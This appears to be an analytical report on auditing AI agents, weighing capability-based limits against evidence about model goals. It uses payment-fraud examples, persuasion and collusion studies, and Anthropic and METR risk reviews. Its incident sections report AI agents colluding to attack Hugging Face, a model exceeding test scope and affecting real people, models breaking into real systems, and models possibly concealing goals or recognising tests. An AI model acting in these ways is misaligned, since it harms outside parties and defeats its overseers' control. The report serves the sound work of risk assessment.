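Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. METR (2026) had earlier put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at about seven months. Time horizons grow about tenfold in a year at the recent rate, compared with about 3.3-fold at the earlier rate.

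A safety margin therefore shrinks faster than it used to. If a harmful task would take a skilled person four times as long as a model's current time horizon, new models would close that gap in two doublings. That would take 14 months at the old rate but just over seven months at the new one.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the true horizon were 2.3 times the measured one, the fourfold margin would be 1.7-fold, and new models would close it in less than three months.

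A time horizon is also a poor guide to whether an agent can do a particular task. A GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes was tested on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also found that agents do worse on messy work than on its tidy, self-contained tasks, so the horizon may overstate what they can do in an ordinary office.

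The trend compares successive models, so it does not mean that an agent already in use doubles its skill every few months. A company that keeps the same model and tools can rely on its audit findings for longer, as long as nobody finds a better way to use them. But its agent may deal with outside agents that run on newer models, and an attacker with a newer model may find a weakness in the company's controls.

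Skill tests are also slow to repeat. METR says one time-horizon evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that developers cannot run capability evaluations constantly. A company might recheck an agent's permissions every hour, but could not repeat a full skill test after every prompt change.

METR researcher Ajeya Cotra makes an argument that favours goal-based audits. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she calls relying only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months. At the recent doubling rate, their time horizons would roughly triple in that time. She argues that developers also need to prevent training from giving models the motivation to cheat.

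Some restrictions should last longer than others, however. A filter that catches today's clumsy forgeries may miss better ones next year. If the company keeps the signing key on a separate device with no connection to the agent, better forgery alone won't let the agent use the key. An auditor's findings can last longer if they rely on restrictions like this, but a person must then use the device to sign legitimate payments.

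### Human approvers can be persuaded

A human officer whose refusal limits what the agents can do is also part of the system. That limit has to hold whatever the agents write in favour of a fraud, so their possible actions include every message they can send the officer.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared in advance, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the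 groups of human persuaders. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at obtaining real donations to a charity.

These results do not show how often an AI agent could talk a finance officer into approving a fraud. The officer can check an invoice against the supplier's records and may lose their job over a mistake, whereas the participants had much less at stake. But an auditor can no longer assume without evidence that human approval always works.

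Shorter, slower replies were a partial remedy. The AI systems normally wrote almost 300 words per reply and responded almost instantly. When their replies were limited to about 50 words and slowed to a minute and a half each, they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A company could impose similar limits on the agent's messages to its officer, though the agent might still be as persuasive as a champion debater. The company could also show the officer only the invoice and the supplier's records, with no message from the agent.

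Persuasion does not change the effectivity function under its strict definition, because the officer can always refuse. The auditor can still account for the risk of persuasion by treating the officer as a possible member of the agents' coalition, or by estimating how often the officer approves frauds when agents argue for them.

### When the list of actions is incomplete

The most serious error in a capability-based audit is to leave out an action or a channel. A small error in measuring skill may change a probability slightly, but an audit that omits one action can conclude that no agent can do something alone when in fact any agent can, and nothing in the calculation will reveal the mistake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) warns that tests may leave out the tools, users, permissions and combinations of components that determine what a system does outside the test.

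We can work out which way such an omission distorts the result. Let *A* be the set of joint actions open to a coalition *C*, and *B* the set open to everyone else. As before, *C* can force a set of outcomes *X* if some *a* in *A* works against every *b* in *B*. Suppose the auditor discovers more actions, while the combinations already listed still lead to the same outcomes.

If the new actions belong to the coalition, its old list *A* becomes a longer list *A*′. Any *a* that worked before is still available and faces the same replies, so it still works. The coalition can force everything it could before, and possibly more:

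*A* ⊆ *A*′ implies *E*(*C*) ⊆ *E*′(*C*)

If the new actions belong to everyone else, *B* becomes *B*′. Any *a* that works against every reply in the longer list also works against every reply in the shorter one. The coalition therefore gains nothing, and it may lose something if one of the new replies defeats its plan:

*B* ⊆ *B*′ implies *E*′(*C*) ⊆ *E*(*C*)

An auditor who wants to avoid missing a danger should therefore assume that the suspected coalition can take any action the auditor is unsure about, and that everyone else cannot. Suppose a payment needs signatures from two of three signers: agent 1, agent 2 and the human officer. The auditor is unsure whether agent 1 can use a copy of agent 2's key, and whether the officer can cancel a payment that the other two have signed.

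| Doubtful action | If the auditor wrongly includes it | If the auditor wrongly leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 signs with agent 2's key | a false alarm about agent 1 | nobody notices that agent 1 can send the money alone |
| The officer cancels a signed payment | nobody notices that agents 1 and 2 can send the money | a false alarm about agents 1 and 2 |

No single list is cautious for every coalition, because an agent that belongs to one coalition is an outsider to another. The auditor can solve this by keeping two lists for each agent, one of confirmed actions and one of possible actions, and calculating each coalition's power twice:

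- The high estimate uses the coalition's possible actions and the others' confirmed actions.
- The low estimate uses the coalition's confirmed actions and the others' possible actions.

If the true lists lie between the confirmed and possible ones, the coalition's true power lies between the two estimates. The coalition can then force any harm that appears in the low estimate and cannot force any that is missing from the high one. The auditor needs to investigate the harms that appear only in the high estimate. In the example, agent 1 can send the money alone under the high estimate but not under the low one, so the auditor should find out whether agent 1 can access the key.

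The effectivity function already assumes that the members of a coalition can choose their actions together, so a secret channel between them adds nothing to what they can force. An auditor can still go wrong by skipping a coalition because its members supposedly cannot communicate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated and attacked an outside company, Hugging Face. An auditor should therefore check what agents could do together even when the design keeps them apart. A channel to an outside system, unlike one between agents, can give a coalition new actions and so increase what it can force.

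The high estimate is reliable only if the list of possible actions is complete, and the list will omit any action that nobody has thought of. Testers can look for missing actions by trying to cause the harm in any way they can, but failing to find one does not prove that the list is complete. The chance of an omission also depends on what the agent can access. A device that can only add or withhold a signature has two possible actions, whereas an agent with a web browser and permission to run code has far more than anyone could list.

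## How well each audit predicts harm and how assessors combine them

An auditor with a complete list of the payments agents' possible actions would know every fraud they could commit, but not how many they would commit. The most direct way to test an audit is to make predictions from it and count how many come true. Researchers have begun to do this for harmless tendencies and for behavior in simulated workplaces. Several incidents in the summer of 2026 provided a rougher test, with real consequences.

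### Predicting test results from propensities

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* asks whether knowing about propensities improves predictions of which tasks a model will get right. It starts from a standard formula in educational testing, in which the chance of success rises with ability:

P(success) = σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the task, and *a* sets how sharply the chance rises. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals 0.5 at zero.

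More ability never hurts in this formula, but too much of a propensity can be as bad as too little. A payments agent with too little caution signs frauds, and one with too much holds up the wages. The paper therefore gives each task an ideal band with a lower limit *b*ₗ and an upper limit *b*ᵤ, and lets *θ* stand for the strength of the propensity:

P(success) = *A* × σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*ₗ)) × σ(*a*(*b*ᵤ − *θ*))

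The factor *a* scales the result so that it reaches 1 in the middle of the band, and narrower bands get a larger *a*. Without the upper limit, the formula becomes the one for ability.

In the paper's example, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the middle option is best. On a scale where higher numbers mean greater risk aversion, the band runs from −3 to 1. With a typical slope, a model at −1 always answers correctly, a model at 1 does so about 54% of the time, and a model at 2 about 17%.

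The researchers measured four propensities:

- a preference for red over blue
- aversion to risk
- introversion
- "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of answering questions beyond one's knowledge

They wrote about 250 easy multiple-choice questions for each propensity, so that a wrong answer would reflect a bias rather than a lack of skill. They then used prompts to push 12 models towards either extreme. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the correlation between the prompted and measured levels was at least 0.9. Introversion was the exception, with only four of the 12 models reaching that correlation.

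To test prediction, the researchers took 360 questions from other benchmarks, half of which had no answer in the text supplied. They trained a program to predict from ratings of how much each question demanded of 18 abilities whether a model would respond correctly. They then added ratings of the propensities each question called for. The table shows the program's average scores for models with three different prompts. A score is the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5.

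| Information about each question | Prompt for too much caution | Neutral prompt | Prompt for overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities only | 0.686 | 0.673 | 0.670 |
| Abilities and ultracrepidarianism | 0.703 | 0.689 | 0.689 |
| Abilities and all four propensities | 0.689 | 0.693 | 0.689 |

Ultracrepidarianism added just under 0.02, so the program ordered about two more pairs in every hundred correctly. The other three propensities added almost nothing, and for the cautious models they cancelled most of the gain. This makes sense, because a liking for red doesn't affect whether a text contains an answer.

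The researchers repeated the comparison on six existing tests, including law school and civil service entrance questions, with three propensities (they dropped colour). When the program had already seen other questions from the same test, propensities improved its score by 0.0015, which could easily be chance. When it predicted results on a test it had never seen, propensities improved its score by 0.019, and 10 of the 12 models showed a gain. This second gain is small, but it is the more useful one for auditors, who usually have to predict behaviour in situations nobody has tested.

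We can infer little about serious harm from these results. The colour preference is a check that the method works. Risk aversion would matter in an agent that invests money, but the models in the experiment were answering quiz questions with nothing at stake. Ultracrepidarianism is the most relevant to serious harm, because an agent that acts on guesses can delete the wrong database.

Even there, the models had no reason to hide the tendency, and the prompts often asked for it openly. Wrong answers are also common enough to train a predictor on, whereas serious harms are rare. The researchers expect propensities to matter more when agents work on long tasks or with others, but they did not test this. In *PropensityBench*, models differed widely under pressure, which fits that expectation.

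### Which agents collude when they can

Any two of the payments agents can force through a fraud, so an auditor who wants to predict fraud needs to know which pairs would commit it. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured whether agents that could collude did so.

Their agents share a job, such as transferring patients between hospitals, assigning software tasks or scheduling meetings. They discuss the job for several rounds, and then each one acts. A known scoring rule gives every agent a share of the group's result, so the researchers can work out each agent's "regret", the extra points it could have earned by acting differently while the others did the same. They measure collusion in actions by comparing a pair with everyone else:

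coalition advantage = average regret of the others − average regret of the pair

If the two agents each missed 1 point and the others each missed 4, the pair's advantage is 3. Separately, a language model reads the agents' messages and rates them for collusion from 0 to 5.

In the main experiment, the researchers gave two agents a private channel and no instruction to misuse it. In another version, they also told the pair to maximise its own joint score. They compared both versions with a group that had only a public channel.

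| Change from the group with no private channel | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose pair gained an advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The count in the middle column is weak evidence for Nakamura and colleagues' conclusion that most models have a propensity to collude without prompting. If a private channel made no difference and gains were as likely as losses, 11 or more of the 19 models would still show a gain about a third of the time. The effect of the instruction is much clearer, because 15 or more would show a gain by chance only about 1% of the time.

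A pair that can talk more may also coordinate better. In one published message from an uninstructed pair, an agent says which task it will take and suggests that its partner take another to avoid duplicating work. The researchers acknowledge they could not fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of extra communication.

The more useful finding for auditors is that agents' messages did not reliably show how they acted. Models whose pairs gained more did not receive higher collusion ratings, and the correlation was slightly negative in both versions. Some agents planned in their messages to collude but acted normally. An auditor who relied on transcripts would have accused some pairs that did no harm and cleared others that gained at their colleagues' expense.

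The hospital experiments also show that how far agents can achieve a goal depends on their access. The researchers told some pairs of agents to favour themselves without lowering the group's score. Pairs that included the agent in charge of shared supplies had a regret of 0.02 to 0.08 on a normalised scale. Pairs of ordinary departments with the same goal had a regret of 0.2 to 0.32, because few of their possible actions helped them. An auditor could have identified the supplies agent from its permissions alone.

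*COLOSSEUM* assumes that the auditor already knows which agents belong to the coalition. Real coalitions can also be far larger than a pair. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, recounts METR's finding that 700 agents worked together in the July attack on Hugging Face. An auditor who tested only pairs would not have looked for a coalition that large.

### Means and motive in real assessments

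Organisations that assess the most advanced models use both kinds of evidence. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with the models' unedited reasoning and private information about how the companies used and monitored them. It asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust.

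METR based that verdict on the agents' limited means rather than on good motives, and it expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The companies could withdraw silently until they approved the release of their information, and METR says its need for good relations with them affected some of its judgments.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 relies much more on goals. It considers eight ways the model might contribute to a later catastrophe, such as underperforming on safety research, planting weaknesses in code or escaping the company's control. Four general claims support its verdict that the risk is very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which assessed a March 2026 version of the report, gave a separate opinion on each claim.

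| Anthropic's claim | Kind of evidence | METR's view of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its training methods are unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals | goals | sufficient | yes |
| Its tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | goals | sufficient | yes |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | capability | significant issues | uncertain |
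| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning, together with safeguards, make ambitious harm very difficult | capability and access | significant issues | yes |

The argument depends on the third claim. Finding no dangerous goal is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden one, so to rely on that finding, assessors need an upper bound on the model's capabilities, which is hard to establish.

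METR objected to both the goal-based and capability-based parts of the case. It thought the model might have recognised that the test scenarios were artificial, and it pointed to milder misbehaviour, such as cheating, that Anthropic's assessment had missed. It also found very little evidence of an upper limit on the model's capabilities. Anthropic had relied mainly on a small survey of its employees, which METR did not expect to catch dangerous new skills reliably. Anthropic had also not used strong elicitation methods, such as further training, to find out how well the model could conceal its reasoning.

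METR nevertheless accepted the overall verdict. It fully agreed with Anthropic's low estimates for five of the eight routes to catastrophe and mostly agreed for the other three. Part of its confidence came from evidence outside both kinds of audit. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. But weeks of public use are weak evidence about harms that are rare or that require access a model has only when its developer uses it internally.

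A similar disagreement arose over the danger that AI will automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February report relied largely on a survey of 16 staff for its evidence and did not adequately support its conclusion. In its May review, METR (2026) accepted the conclusion based on other evidence. Better tests do not always settle the matter. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 and could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities.

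### What the incidents of 2026 tested

In April, Anthropic published an assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not believe that the model had dangerous, coherent goals or that it could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. Anthropic had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, but judged that this tendency did not significantly raise the risk of very harmful actions.

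That summer a related model showed the same propensity in public. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards and deliberately given it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. That is 21% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%.

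Anthropic also reported three incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during other tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes all the incidents to poor operational security and two tendencies in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in documents about earlier models.

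The assessors found the right tendencies before they caused trouble, which is a point in favour of goal-based audits. But they did not forecast how often the tendencies would appear or how far a model would go in acting on them. Documents of this kind list many faults, so it is not surprising that some later matter. The April verdict was also about catastrophic harm, which the incidents did not cause.

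The incidents are also mixed evidence for capability-based audits. In the Institute's test, an auditor could have seen the danger from the setup, because a skilled hacking agent had open internet access and no safeguards. In Anthropic's three cases, overlooking the models' internet access was a more damaging mistake than misjudging their goals. The models reached the internet because an outside company had misconfigured the test environment, so an auditor who worked from the intended permissions would have concluded that they could not attack anyone.

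Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It kept the new rating in the documentation for Claude Fable 5.1, where it attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents. The estimate concerns catastrophic risk, although the behaviour observed in the incidents was far from catastrophic.

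### A chain that starts with capability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the revised argument in eight claims. It divides misalignment into three kinds: problems the company already knows about, unknown problems that would appear across a wide range of situations, and unknown problems that appear only in particular circumstances. For each kind, it breaks the risk into three factors:

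risk = probability that the problem exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The total is the sum over the three kinds. This resembles Huang and colleagues' product of motive, capability and evasion, but it does not require every factor to be small. Known misalignment certainly exists, so its first factor is high, and Anthropic argues that the other two are low. For unknown problems across many situations, the argument depends mostly on the first factor. Anthropic considers such problems very unlikely, but claims only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to limit the damage if it is wrong.

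The first of the eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the skills needed to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Several later claims depend on this one, so, as in the Opus 4.6 report, the findings about goals are only as reliable as the finding about capability.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that the formula is true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. He also questions how reassuring it is that a problem appears only in particular circumstances, because those might be the ones where the model is confident nobody is testing it. He doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour, since its models had hacked real websites during tests and the company found out only when it reviewed old records. He still agrees that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities for now, and that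 "low" is a reasonable overall rating.

Outside checks on these reports vary in depth. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication but removed nothing. METR had much more access to private data for its November review of the section on automated research.

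### What rules ask for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for both kinds of evidence. It lists a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (what this report calls access) as sources of risk that developers should consider.

Companies' own safety frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds. When a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company has to add safeguards or hold the model back. Anthropic's August report updated two of these thresholds, for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. According to Mowshowitz, the weapons threshold now depends on whether a model could substitute for scarce human expertise. Neither threshold includes what the model is inclined to do.

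A capability threshold suits this purpose because a company can write it down before it builds the model. There is no agreed equivalent for goals. METR complained that Anthropic never said what frequency or kind of misbehaviour would count against its claim that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals. Without such a standard, a company can dismiss each new example as undesirable but minor.

One weakness of thresholds is that a company has a reason to move one when a model crosses it and the risk still seems low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both can be true, because a model should cross an early-warning threshold well before the danger arrives. Mowshowitz expects companies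 to move thresholds in this situation, and argues that they should honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count.

### Limiting the worst case and forecasting likely harm

These assessments mix two uses of an audit: limiting the worst that could happen and estimating what probably will happen. A company may want both, but each use needs different evidence.

Suppose the bank lets the payments agents send at most £50,000 a day, and an independent accountant checks the account every seven days and would stop any fraud. The agents can then steal at most £350,000 before the accountant stops them, so a single theft of £400,000 would prove the audit wrong. The auditor can work out this maximum without knowing the agents' goals, but does need to know that the bank enforces the daily limit, that the agents cannot change it, that they have no other route to the money and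 that they cannot mislead the accountant.

A worst-case limit is a poor guide to priorities, though. Suppose the agents could also delay the company's wages, at a cost of £20,000. Theft would be more urgent if the company ranked the two by worst case. But if tests suggest a 0.1% chance of the full theft in a given month and a 10% chance of a delay, the expected monthly loss is £350 from theft and £2,000 from delays, so the company should probably fix the delays first. This ranking is only as reliable as the estimated propensities. If the tests had underestimated the chance of theft by a factor of ten, the expected monthly loss from theft would be £3,500, and the company should probably address theft first.

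To make such a forecast, an auditor needs to know how often the agents misbehave in conditions like those they will work in, how common those conditions are, whether the agents tend to misbehave together, and how much damage each failure does. Evidence about goals helps when the company plans to use the agents in conditions that nobody has tested. Capability still matters, because an agent that wants to commit fraud but cannot forge an invoice does less harm.

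People can also check forecasts against events, but they need more than one event. If an auditor had predicted that Mythos 5 would exceed its instructions in 1% of runs, nine cases in 43 would have refuted the prediction, because the chance of seeing that many at that rate is less than one in a billion. A prediction of 20% would have fitted well. Assessors could publish such predictions before each test and keep a record of how often they were right.

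Assessors cannot build such a record for catastrophes, because even one would be unacceptable. They can only forecast milder misconduct and assume that it is evidence about severe misconduct, as Anthropic did when it raised its rating. That assumption may fail for a model that behaves well until the stakes are high. When a single failure would be intolerable, auditors therefore have more reason to rely on a limit that holds whatever the agents' goals are, provided the list of what the agents can do is complete.
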